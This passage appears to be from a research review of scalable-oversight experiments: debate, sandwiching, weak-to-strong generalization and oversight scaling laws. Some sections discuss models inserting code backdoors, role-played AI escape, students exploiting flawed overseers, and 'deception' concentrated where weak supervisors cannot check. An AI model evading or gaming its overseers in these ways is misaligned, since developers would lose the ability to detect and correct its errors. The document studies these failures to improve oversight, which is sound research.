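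The other tasks covered maths, logic, exam questions, truthfulness and questions about images, and the judge saw everything the advisers saw. Debate still beat consultancy on all of them, but it had little or no advantage over direct answering, even when the judge was weaker than the debaters. Most of debate's benefit on the reading tasks therefore seems to come from giving the judge facts it couldn't otherwise see.

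Kenton and colleagues also let the advisers choose which answer to argue for. In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced by correct and incorrect choices. In open debate, the judge was much better at rejecting incorrect choices and slightly worse at accepting correct ones. A model trained on rewards from open consultancy would therefore learn that wrong answers earn as much reward as correct ones.

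### Small judges with nothing hidden

In the proposer-critic version of debate, one model writes a solution and defends it, and a second model chooses whether to agree. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. The judge saw the whole problem and the solution, and decided whether the solution was correct.

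The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 0.41.

| Task | Debater (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
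|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The gains for the gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B judges are within the noise. The gain for the largest open pair remained statistically significant but halved to 7.3 points with a simpler judging prompt, mostly because the judge did better in consultancy.

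Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped if the critic was better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was on its own. For the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic and the judge were about equally good at it. The difference in ability between debater and judge doesn't explain the results, because the code pair with the widest gap in solve rate, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, gained nothing from debate.

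The judge also had to check the critic's claims for itself. The researchers reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the claims themselves. The gpt-oss judge did so 67–82% of the time in the two versions of consultancy, but only 16–31% of the time when there was a critic. The Qwen3-4B judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Both tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it. The judges that gained from debate almost always checked.

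The study has only five pairs, and the three that gained are also the most capable, so the comparison can't show whether a small judge would gain from a critic much better than itself. Before using debate, researchers can still measure whether the critic marks solutions better than the judge does. They can also leave out later rounds, because the critic's first message accounted for the whole gain. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not help on the code tasks, so the benefit came from the independent check rather than the extra computing.

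*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a worse result for small judges. Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. None of the three open models used as judges, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, became significantly more accurate after reading the debates. When the researchers simply asked for an answer before and after, all three got worse. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about chance, after reading two equally fluent arguments.

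Among larger judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Judges that are already this accurate have little room to improve. Carro and colleagues also gave the open models false beliefs in advance, to imitate people with misconceptions, and debate did not significantly improve their accuracy in those tests either.

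In the 2024 experiments, small judges, including Gemma 7B, did better with debate than with assigned consultancy, but assigned consultancy is a weak baseline. When no information is hidden from them, small judges have gained little from debate over open consultancy or direct answering. Training may partly explain this. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models do well at direct answering because developers train and test them on answering questions, and that judging a debate is unfamiliar to them. They suggest fine-tuning judges on debates, which the 2026 studies of small judges did not do.

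### What happened with people as judges

Khan and colleagues provide the closest comparison between human and model judges, since both judged debates about the same kind of story without being able to read it. Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over unaided answering for both people and models. But people did much better than models in consultancies, so debate's lead over consultancy was 10 points for people and 22 for models. An experiment with only model judges would have correctly ranked debate above consultancy, but its estimate of debate's advantage would have been more than twice the figure for people.

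People were probably better at noticing when a lone adviser avoided a question, but they can still be fooled. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in a 2023 study of human consultancies, by Julian Michael and colleagues, to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

Human studies of debate have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues describe two experiments from 2022 in which short debates written by people did not significantly help human judges on QuALITY. Michael and colleagues found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues' stronger result with GPT-4-Turbo may reflect better models, better prompts or the selection of persuasive arguments.

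Carro and colleagues ran the human version of their experiment with people who had no special knowledge of the topics. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while accuracy with consultancy barely changed (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The study had 507 participants across five conditions, and the debate percentages fit a group of 92, with 38 right beforehand and 53 afterwards. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final score has a standard error of about five points, so the debate group ended up only slightly better than chance.

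The people also started out 31 points less accurate than Gemma-3-4B. About half held a false belief about the general topic, and many of the wrong claims followed from it. Debate therefore had more room to raise the people's accuracy and more room to lower the model's. Questions on which both start at about the same accuracy would be a fairer test of whether small models can stand in for people.

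Combining several people's answers helped more. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Voting produced no significant gain among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and a majority vote corrects few of them. Panels of seven drawn from five commercial models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges discussed the question after the debate.

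### Using debate to improve the weak labels

In sandwiching, debate helps the judge decide one question at a time. It can also help a weak supervisor label training data for a strong student, which combines sandwiching with weak-to-strong generalization. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Lang and colleagues did this in 2025 by fine-tuning the weak supervisor on data generated by strong debaters. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' judges, the supervisor learns to use the debaters' arguments before it labels anything.

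*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* keeps the weak judge fixed and uses its verdicts on debates as the reward for training the stronger model. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rather than a person rates the responses. Because the judge isn't trained, any improvement in the training signal has to come from the debate.

Improving the supervisor complicates the scoring because PGR is measured from the supervisor's score. Suppose a supervisor scores 0.70, a student trained on its labels scores 0.78, and the ceiling is 0.86, so PGR is 0.5. Debate then raises the supervisor to 0.76 and the student to 0.80. The student has improved, but PGR falls to 0.4 if it is measured from the new supervisor's score and rises to 0.63 if it is measured from the original's. Comparing the students' accuracies directly avoids the problem.

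The method also needs a control to test whether the disagreement between debaters matters. A supervisor fine-tuned on one-sided explanations from the same strong model might improve just as much by learning information from the strong model. The supervisor could also learn the strong model's mistakes. If the debaters and the student are the same model, the new labels would then repeat errors the student already tends to make, and a student gains less from a supervisor whose errors overlap with its own.

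### Oversight as a function of the capability gap

A single pair of models can't show what happens as the stronger one pulls further ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to evade it, and fitted the results with Elo ratings, which chess uses to predict who will win. The overseer's chance of success is

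1 / (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

With equal ratings, the chance is 50%. If the overseer is 400 points behind, it is about 9%.

Each model gets a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play properly, then rise linearly with general ability, then level off once the model plays as well as the game allows. Programs that models wrote to play a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

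The researchers tested four games:

- Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy
- debate, with the judge as overseer
- finding a backdoor, or hidden malicious behaviour, in code
- a role-played scenario in which an AI tries to escape from its developer.

In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the judge's rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' rating barely changed with theirs. This should happen when advisers oppose each other, since extra skill helps both sides. The results were similar on QuALITY and a set of logic puzzles, but the ratings were mostly flat on BoolQ. In the backdoor game, general ability raised the attacker's rating much more than the overseer's, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked.

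Engels and colleagues also estimated the success rate of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall rate is the product of the rates for each step. When the final system was 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, the estimated rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape scenario.

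Intermediate steps help only if an overseer has an advantage over a system of the same ability. Suppose ratings in an oversight game rise point for point with general ability, and the final system is 400 points above the overseer. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, one direct check succeeds 9% of the time, while two checks across 200-point gaps both succeed 24% × 24%, or 6%, of the time. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one check succeeds 50% of the time, two both succeed 76% × 76%, or 58%, of the time, and four all succeed only 52% of the time. Bootstrapping in weak-to-strong training has a similar limit.

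The debate estimate may look better than it is. Engels and colleagues modelled their debates on Kenton and colleagues' setup, in which the judge chooses between two answers. If success means choosing the right one, random guessing succeeds half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The estimate also assumes that the debaters oppose each other rather than cooperate to deceive the judge. The straight-line fits may not hold for systems far beyond those tested.

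### Tasks with errors that experts have checked

A good sandwiching task is too hard for the judge alone, and the adviser can do it better than the judge but not perfectly. Bowman and colleagues had to drop two people who were too good at the task, and Gemma-3-4B answered most questions correctly without help in Carro and colleagues' test. BoolQ can cause the same problem when researchers hide the article, because a judge may answer the question without it.

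Experiments also need to show why the judge reached its verdict. A judge that rejects a wrong solution because it looks untidy scores as well as one that finds the mistake, but rejecting untidy solutions will fail when a wrong solution is tidy. Telling the two judges apart requires solutions whose errors experts have already located.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five datasets of this kind, made up of long solutions, some correct and some flawed. Four cover medicine, science, maths and programming, and the fifth mixes law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The annotations usually mark where the error is or describe what is wrong. Sizes range from 40 law solutions, with 522 annotated sentences in all, to 1,266 programming items.

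On most of the datasets, Recchia and colleagues tested whether models could decide if a solution was correct and whether they could identify the error in a flawed one. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at the first task but clearly worse at the second, so recording only verdicts would have missed the difference between them.

The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and a human expert's answer matched the reference in 26%. The low human score suggests that some of these faults are ambiguous, so the test may partly measure agreement over wording. A Claude model judged whether each description matched the expert's, which adds another source of error.

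Some tasks in the datasets suit sandwiching. On judging whether programs are correct, and on finding errors in Lojban and medical answers, at least one model was clearly worse than a second, which was worse than the best model or the experts. Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest on several tasks, so it could serve as the judge. A researcher with one graphics card would need a much smaller judge and would have to check that it does better than chance, since an adviser can't help a judge that doesn't understand the question.

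Such tasks also go out of date. The best models in the study already matched or beat the human baseline on most datasets. On the medical questions, the best model scored 0.94 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, while one clinician scored 0.55. Researchers can still use these tasks for sandwiching with older or smaller advisers, but experts would have to write and check harder problems to test the strongest current models.

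## Whether the small experiments stand in for the oversight problem

Researchers run these experiments to learn about people supervising systems that know more than they do. To get from a pair of small Qwen or Llama models to that situation, a reader has to accept six premises:

1. A weak model makes the kinds of mistakes a human supervisor would make.
2. The student does not simply learn to predict its supervisor, mistakes included.
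3. The student's knowledge did not come from human answers in its pretraining text.
4. The student is not working against its overseer.
5. The effects persist as models grow.
6. Somebody can check whether the training worked.

Burns and colleagues pointed out two of the weak spots themselves. The first, imitation saliency, is that imitating supervisors may be much easier for future models than for today's students. The second, pretraining leakage, is that the students' pretraining data may already have included human-level answers to their tasks. They also list the assumptions behind their wider plan and warn that these aren't necessarily valid.

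### Human mistakes and model mistakes

A small model is weak because it has little capacity and was trained on less text. A person reviewing a superhuman system's work would be weak for other reasons, such as fatigue, lack of time or a mistaken belief shared with colleagues. Even if the two were equally accurate, they could fail on different questions. That matters because, in OpenAI's tests, equally accurate labels with different error patterns produced very different student models.

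Burns and colleagues have some indirect evidence that different things are hard for small models and for people. They asked GPT-4 to pick the easier question in many pairs and turned its choices into difficulty ratings. They compared these ratings with human difficulty ratings, where those existed, and with a weak model's confidence. The measures agreed fairly well on reasoning tasks such as competition maths, but not on some of the language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, but these were sometimes easy for small models because the extra text gave more context. Most replications use language tasks, where the match seems to be worse.

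A few studies use labels from real people. In one by Ye and colleagues, rushed online workers seem to have compared answers better than the small models did. Even so, DPO with a light penalty improved the model quickly and then stalled, much as it had in the simulations. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that rushed people may not make the same errors as people who lack the ability to do a task, and suggest competition maths or coding as a closer test.

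In the second round, the workers accepted fewer of the model's answers. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers may have become too complex for people to judge in a minute, or may have been no better than the ones already in the dataset. The first explanation would be a small instance of the oversight problem, but the experiment can't separate the two.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, compares crowdsourced human labels with correct ones on three tasks: checking solutions to grade-school maths problems, judging answers to TruthfulQA's trick questions, and choosing the better of two responses. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has a model label the data itself and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. This worked as well as training on correct labels and better than training on the crowd's labels. So ordinary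 human labels, like a small model's, can leave some of a larger model's ability unused. The result doesn't show whether the crowd and a small model leave the same part unused.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether a small model can stand in for human supervisors. They could have people and a small model label the same questions, use the CAPA formula to measure how much their errors overlap, match the two sets of labels for accuracy, and train one student on each set. Burns and colleagues suggested something similar, with eight- or nine-year-olds supervising the strongest available models. If the two students turned out similar, the small model would be a fair substitute for people on that task.

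The standard design also gives the weak supervisor an advantage that people won't have. The small model learns its task from correct labels, on the same kind of data it will later label. Nobody could train human supervisors on correct labels for work that no human can do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* removed part of this advantage, and some of its students performed worse than their supervisors. Sandwiching has a similar problem. When a judge is weak only because researchers hid a story from it, a single quotation can give it the information it lacks.

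People can also be worse supervisors than small models, as the human judges were at the start of Carro and colleagues' debates. Many of those judges shared a false belief, and the weak-to-strong replications aren't designed to reproduce that kind of error.

### Copying the supervisor

Training on weak labels always rewards copying the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor gives yes-or-no labels that are 70% accurate. A student that knows the truth but can't predict the mistakes does best by giving the true answer a probability of 0.7, for an average loss of about 0.61. A student that correctly predicts every label, including the wrong ones, can bring its loss close to zero. The student stays truthful only if the mistakes are hard to learn in the time available.

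In OpenAI's runs, the weak supervisors' mistakes seemed hard to learn. Larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students did, on both reward modelling and the language tasks. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have trouble fitting the errors of a smaller pretrained model, at least with limited data, and note that earlier studies of training one model on another's outputs found something similar.

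The trend might not hold for human supervisors. Pretraining text contains very little that resembles a small language model's guesses about science questions, but a great deal that people wrote, including their mistakes. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people then train it on their own judgements, it may find predicting those judgements the easiest thing to learn. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this failure in 2022 and called the result a human simulator. Burns and colleagues mentioned the same risk when they announced their results, saying that imitation may be easier for future models, which could make generalization harder.

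One experiment tested the worry about imitation by making the supervisors easy to imitate. It used a mid-sized model's internal representation of each SciQ question, a long list of numbers. The supervisors were linear classifiers that could use only the first part of the list. The student was a linear classifier that could use all of it, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. The supervisors were trained on 10,000 examples and the student on 13,000 weak labels.

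The student hardly improved on its supervisors, and it agreed with them far more often than they were right. The researchers then trained it on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the weak labels' accuracy, and the student did much better than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student recovered to about that supervisor's original accuracy, which means it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

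In a second experiment, every question included a sentence that stated the weak supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought, so the student only had to read the label to copy it.

| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The error on the last figure is about 0.11, so the average is indistinguishable from zero, but the confidence loss produced real gains on a few tasks.

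This is an extreme case, and no one expects future models to find their supervisor's verdict written in the question. It marks one end of a range, and the other end is random mistakes, where students do very well. A superhuman model supervised by people would fall somewhere between, and nobody knows where. Results from another of OpenAI's artificial label sets suggest that its place in the range depends on ordinary features of human error. When the researchers put all the mistakes on the longest questions, students copied them much faster than they copied a real weak model's mistakes. People who skim long documents could well make errors like that.

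Replications on small models provide little evidence about this premise so far, because their supervisors are also small language models. The linear-classifier test needs no fine-tuning, so a replicator could repeat it on any open model in an afternoon. The test would show how much of a method's gain remains when the student can copy its supervisor perfectly.

### Answers in the pretraining text

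Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that questions like SciQ's appeared in some form in GPT-4's pretraining data. A student model trained on thousands of science quizzes and their answers needs only a hint that it should answer one. A superhuman system may instead have learned its most important skills without any human having written down what good performance looks like, for example through reinforcement learning, and those skills could be harder to bring out.

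Some evidence fits this worry. On seven representative language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning on correct labels with putting five correct examples in the prompt. Prompting did poorly with most model sizes, but with the largest models it was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks, so the relevant knowledge was fairly easy to draw out of those models. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning because prompting has the model continue a familiar kind of text.

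Chess is a partial exception to the leakage problem. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or above, but those games record the moves people chose, while the puzzles ask for the best moves. The recovered share of the gap also shrank as students grew on chess, unlike on the language tasks. The comparison can't show whether less leakage caused this difference, because the chess task also requires the model to write out a move and used a different training recipe.

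The best test of this premise is the image experiment with AlexNet as the supervisor, because its DINO students were pretrained without labels. The researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of each student, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, and tested it on another 10,000.

| Student | AlexNet | Student's score | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
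| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat AlexNet by a clear margin, given that the standard error on each score is about half a point with 10,000 test images. Since DINO never saw a category label in pretraining, the students can't have been recalling human labels. Weak supervision can therefore bring out knowledge that a model acquired without being shown the task.

It is less clear how far this generalizes. The ViT student gained more points than the ResNet student but recovered a smaller share of its gap, so the two results are not reliable evidence about the effect of student size, especially as the architectures differ and the researchers trained one classifier for 5 epochs and the other for 20. Training only a linear layer also limits the student's ability to copy AlexNet, which makes imitation less of a danger than in ordinary fine-tuning. The categories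 are also ones that people invented for objects they can recognise, whereas a superhuman skill might not match any distinction a supervisor already makes. The same kind of student also did worse than AlexNet on many kinds of corrupted photograph, so the effect is not robust even within image classification.

There is some theoretical support for the idea that a student needn't have seen the answers. In the model that Awano and Suzuki analyse, pretraining only narrows down where the right direction for a task lies. They also use the model to interpret OpenAI's generative fine-tuning. They argue that training on task-related text concentrates the student's own generated examples on the right task, and that the degree of concentration limits how accurate the student can become. If so, unlabelled text from the right field could partly make up for the missing answers.

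*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that, on tasks where the models were already far better than people, its label-free method brought out that ability significantly better than training on human labels did. So it is sometimes possible to draw out skills that the human labelers lack, but the result counts against relying on plain fine-tuning with human supervisors to do it.

### A student working against its overseer

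The basic weak-to-strong experiment uses a base model that hasn't been trained to pursue goals of its own, so if it does badly, the cause is a lack of skill or a poor supervision signal. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that superhuman base models will likewise be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so won't be pretending to be aligned when their developers start fine-tuning them. If that is wrong, a student could follow its supervisor's intent only on what the supervisor checks, and a high PGR on checkable tasks wouldn't reveal it.

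Researchers can probe this by deliberately making the model an adversary. They build a flawed overseer, whose score is the model's reward, and a trusted reference overseer without the flaw. They then add a bonus for any difference between the two scores, so the model gets the most reward for work that the flawed overseer rates highly and the trusted one rates poorly. A method that still produces good work under this pressure has passed a harder test than one that succeeds once with a cooperative model.

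In a small experiment of this kind, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model learned one side of a word-association game, and the overseers were short programs with known defects. When a flawed overseer had no help, the bonus considerably lowered the true quality of the work but barely changed the overseer's score. With two oversight methods that helped the overseer, it took a worse defect and a larger bonus to produce a visible effect. Each method either fully made up for a given defect or did nothing, and neither helped an overseer whose judgement was biased.

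When the overseer had a defect that the method didn't cover, the true score levelled off during training, even without the bonus, while the overseer's score kept rising. Rewarding a model through an overseer who can't see everything is enough to cause this, without any hostile intent. The experiment is unrealistic in other ways, though. Its designers knew exactly what was wrong with each overseer, which a developer supervising a superhuman system would not know.

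Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for a related problem in the weak-to-strong design itself. They trained students to prefer harmless responses, using a weak model's labels, then gave them a second, conflicting objective. In one version, the training loss directly rewarded the student for harmful choices it already leaned towards. In a more realistic version, the student also trained on examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. A conflicting goal always reduces accuracy somewhat, so Yang and colleagues examined where the reduction occurred.

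They counted a test item as known to a model if, after training on correct labels, the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. Then they calculated

deception score = lost items that the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't / all lost items

An item is lost if the student gets it right when trained for harmlessness alone but wrong when the conflicting goal is present. If 100 items are lost, and the strong model gets 35 of them right while the weak model gets those same 35 wrong, the score is 0.35.

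In reward modelling with GPT-2 and OPT models, the scores were about 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Scores were higher with more capable students and lower with more capable supervisors. Part of the rise is automatic, because a stronger student knows more things that its supervisor doesn't. If the losses were spread evenly over the test set, the score would equal the share of items that the student knows and the supervisor doesn't. Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than that share, so the losses were becoming concentrated on those items.

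They interpret this as stronger models becoming more prone to deceive, but a simpler cause can explain part of it. In the version with a direct reward for harmful choices, the extra term has half the weight of the ordinary loss and applies only when the student already leans toward the wrong answer. Such a student settles at the weak label divided by 1.5. If the supervisor gives the right answer 0.9, the student is drawn back to 0.6 and so favors the right answer again. If the supervisor gives it 0.6, the student settles at 0.4 and stays wrong. The student recovers only if the weak label is above 0.75, which is also the threshold below which the researchers say the supervisor doesn't know the answer. The student's errors therefore persist where the supervisor is unsure because its labels pull less strongly toward the right answer there.

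This arithmetic doesn't explain all the results. The pattern also appeared at other thresholds, with the helpfulness data, and in preference optimisation, where the student sees only which response the supervisor chose, not the supervisor's confidence. Those cases could have a similar cause, since a less confident supervisor is wrong more often and so gives a less consistent signal, but the study doesn't test this. The study's score also doesn't show that the student knew what it was getting wrong. An item counts as known if a copy trained on correct labels was confident about it, and the weakly trained student may have got it right by only a small margin.

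Yang and colleagues also ran a test with no conflicting goal. Students trained on weak labels made errors that students trained on correct labels didn't, and these errors were concentrated where only the strong model was knowledgeable. But the weak labels are also wrong more often in that region, so copying them would produce the same pattern. The researchers say they can't tell whether copying explains the errors.

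Whatever the cause, when goals conflict, harm can occur where the supervisor is least able to notice it, and an overall accuracy score won't show this. Training the student only on labels that were both correct and confident did not reduce the effect. Placing a model of intermediate size between the supervisor and a Mistral 7B student did reduce it and also improved accuracy, but much of the effect remained. To add the deception score to an ordinary weak-to-strong run, a replicator needs to train only one more model, a student with a conflicting goal. The rest of the score comes from the predictions of models that the run already trains.

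### Larger models and wider gaps

Results have changed with model size in too many ways for anyone to extrapolate a figure from small models to larger ones with confidence. Language tasks and chess show opposite trends, the confidence loss helps only when the gap between supervisor and student is very wide, and a method that worked on small Qwen models gave no measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a harmful effect grew as the supervisor-student gap widened.

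The ranking of methods also changes with model size. When Burns and colleagues put weakly labelled examples in the student's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, small students did badly. The largest students did as well as with plain fine-tuning or better, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting. Someone who compared prompting and fine-tuning only on small models would have dropped prompting too early. EleutherAI likewise says its own negative results may not hold for larger models.

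How far the results need to generalize depends on the plan. Burns and colleagues want to align the first model that can do alignment research and then have it work on aligning the next, rather than supervise a vastly superhuman system directly. They suggest this might mean bridging a gap of at most about four orders of magnitude in effective compute, or a factor of 10,000. They also assume moderately superhuman models will be around long enough to do the work.

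Under EleutherAI's assumption, a 10,000-fold gap in compute corresponds to a student with 100 times as many parameters as its supervisor. EleutherAI's own pair of models covers about two and a half of those four orders of magnitude. A half-billion-parameter model supervising a 72-billion-parameter one would cover all four. Models of both sizes are openly available, so outsiders could test the full gap, though not on a single graphics card.

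Even if the capability gap between the two models is as wide as the one between people and a superhuman system, it may cover the wrong range of abilities. In every open-model experiment here, both models mostly do things that people can do, and there is no agreed way to place a person on a scale of pretraining compute. When a half-billion-parameter model supervises a large one, the large one has already learned the subject from people who understand it. A person supervising a superhuman system would have to judge work that no person could have taught it to do. If results hold steady across a wide range of model sizes, it is more plausible that they continue past the human level, but they can't show what happens there.

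### Checking without an answer key

Every PGR in the replications depends on ground-truth labels. The weak-to-strong student never trains on them, but the researchers use them to check whether the training worked, and someone overseeing a superhuman system may not have such labels. That is why EleutherAI called for a more reliable validation set. Even if a model happens to generalize correctly, people still have to verify that it did.

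OpenAI's runs give a rough estimate of how much is lost when correct answers are unavailable during training. On the language tasks with a wide gap between supervisor and student, stopping training according to the correct answers instead of the weak labels raised PGR by about 15 points with plain fine-tuning, but only about five with the confidence loss. A good method can therefore make correct answers less important during training, but researchers needed those answers to find out that the method was good.

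One substitute is to check the model on problems that people can solve and trust it on the rest. Burns and colleagues' chess data show how this can go wrong. They fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, with maximum chess ratings from 800 to 1300. The models improved on average, often even on puzzles somewhat harder than the ones they had trained on. But on puzzles rated 2000 or above, they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. A supervisor who could check only the easier puzzles would have seen a clear gain and no sign that it stopped on harder ones.

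Another possibility is to look for properties that a correct student should have and that can be measured without an answer key. Burns and colleagues suggest three. The student should sometimes disagree with its supervisor, its answers should be consistent with each other, and training shouldn't have to change the model very much. Each could help expose a failure, but a student could pass all three and still be wrong. A human simulator would disagree with any particular supervisor who made a slip, and would give consistent answers because a typical person's views are fairly consistent.

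*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* makes the first of these properties precise with a theorem that ties the student's gain to its disagreement with the weak labels, which anyone can measure. The paper proposes using this disagreement to predict the gain and to choose between supervisors. But disagreement measures only the student's improvement, not its final error. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 0.30 and its student disagrees with it by 0.10, while another has an error of 0.15 and its student disagrees by 0.02. The first student's error is at most 0.20 and the second's is at most 0.13, so the student that improved less is the safer choice. Working this out requires knowing the supervisors' errors, which again takes correct answers.

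Methods that use the student's own opinions need checking most. When EleutherAI repeatedly retrained a student on its own labels, it warned that after many rounds the student might settle on whatever pattern came most naturally to it, whether or not that pattern was related to the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* shows that this needn't happen with a label-free method. A chat assistant trained with the method's help matched, on average, one trained on production-quality human labels, but it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. Its developers needed trustworthy tests in each area to see these differences.

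Researchers will usually have some test cases with known answers. Experts can spend weeks on a few hard cases, and some claims can be checked later, such as a forecast or a prediction that a program will crash. But such a set would be small. With 100 test cases and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is four percentage points, which is larger than most reported gains from new training methods. Researchers could use the set to detect that a student model had gone badly wrong, but not to tell which of two decent methods was better.

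### Useful models of the problem, or tricks for a dataset

Part of the case for the small experiments is that nobody can yet study people supervising a broadly superhuman system, and waiting until it is possible would mean learning from failures with serious consequences. With two models and a labelled dataset, a researcher can get an answer in hours on almost any task and can change one thing at a time. Burns and colleagues claim only that their setup removes one of the main differences between earlier experiments and the real problem. They recommend listing the remaining differences, testing how much the results depend on each, and revising the setup as models change.

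Burns and colleagues also propose judging whether the work is on the right track by whether its methods are useful on current models. If researchers could make GPT-4 follow instructions well using only GPT-3-level supervision, with no people involved, developers would save money immediately. A method that never proves useful on current models would be a bad sign, but usefulness today isn't enough. Putting a few examples in a prompt works well now, yet Burns and colleagues avoided relying on it because they expect it to draw out what people would write rather than what the model knows.

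The case against treating the small experiments as stand-ins is that a benchmark with a single score rewards whatever raises the score. For example, OpenAI's confidence loss requires half the student's answers to be "yes", which suits only balanced datasets. This rule made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few. On real work, nobody would know the proportion of "yes" answers in advance, and the rule isn't practical for tasks with many possible answers. Anthropic's agents found many more shortcuts like this in days, and in the small-model results, methods that help on one dataset often hurt on another.

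PGR is also the wrong measure for some uses. It is calculated from average accuracy on a fixed test set, but a developer would want to use the student as a reward model and train another system to score highly on it. That training would favour outputs the student wrongly scores highly, so a few serious mistakes could matter more than the average. Burns and colleagues listed this as an open question and did not study the reinforcement-learning step. Their plan assumes either that the student's judgement will be robust enough or that developers will need to optimise only a little against it.

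The objection is strongest against experiments that rank training methods, because a ranking depends on the dataset, the models and the amount of tuning, and can reverse with model size. It is much weaker against experiments that deliberately break one premise and measure the result, such as OpenAI's tests with the weak label in the prompt and with image models, and Yang and colleagues' test with a conflicting goal. Each concerns a particular cause, and anyone can repeat it on other models. None requires the largest models, and a small group could run all three for less than it would cost to search for a slightly better loss function.

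Most small-model work has developed new methods on the standard datasets. Few people have tried the experiments that would be most informative about human oversight. These would use weak labels from real non-experts on a task they can't do, a student pretrained to predict those particular people, and a test set that nobody had used for tuning.
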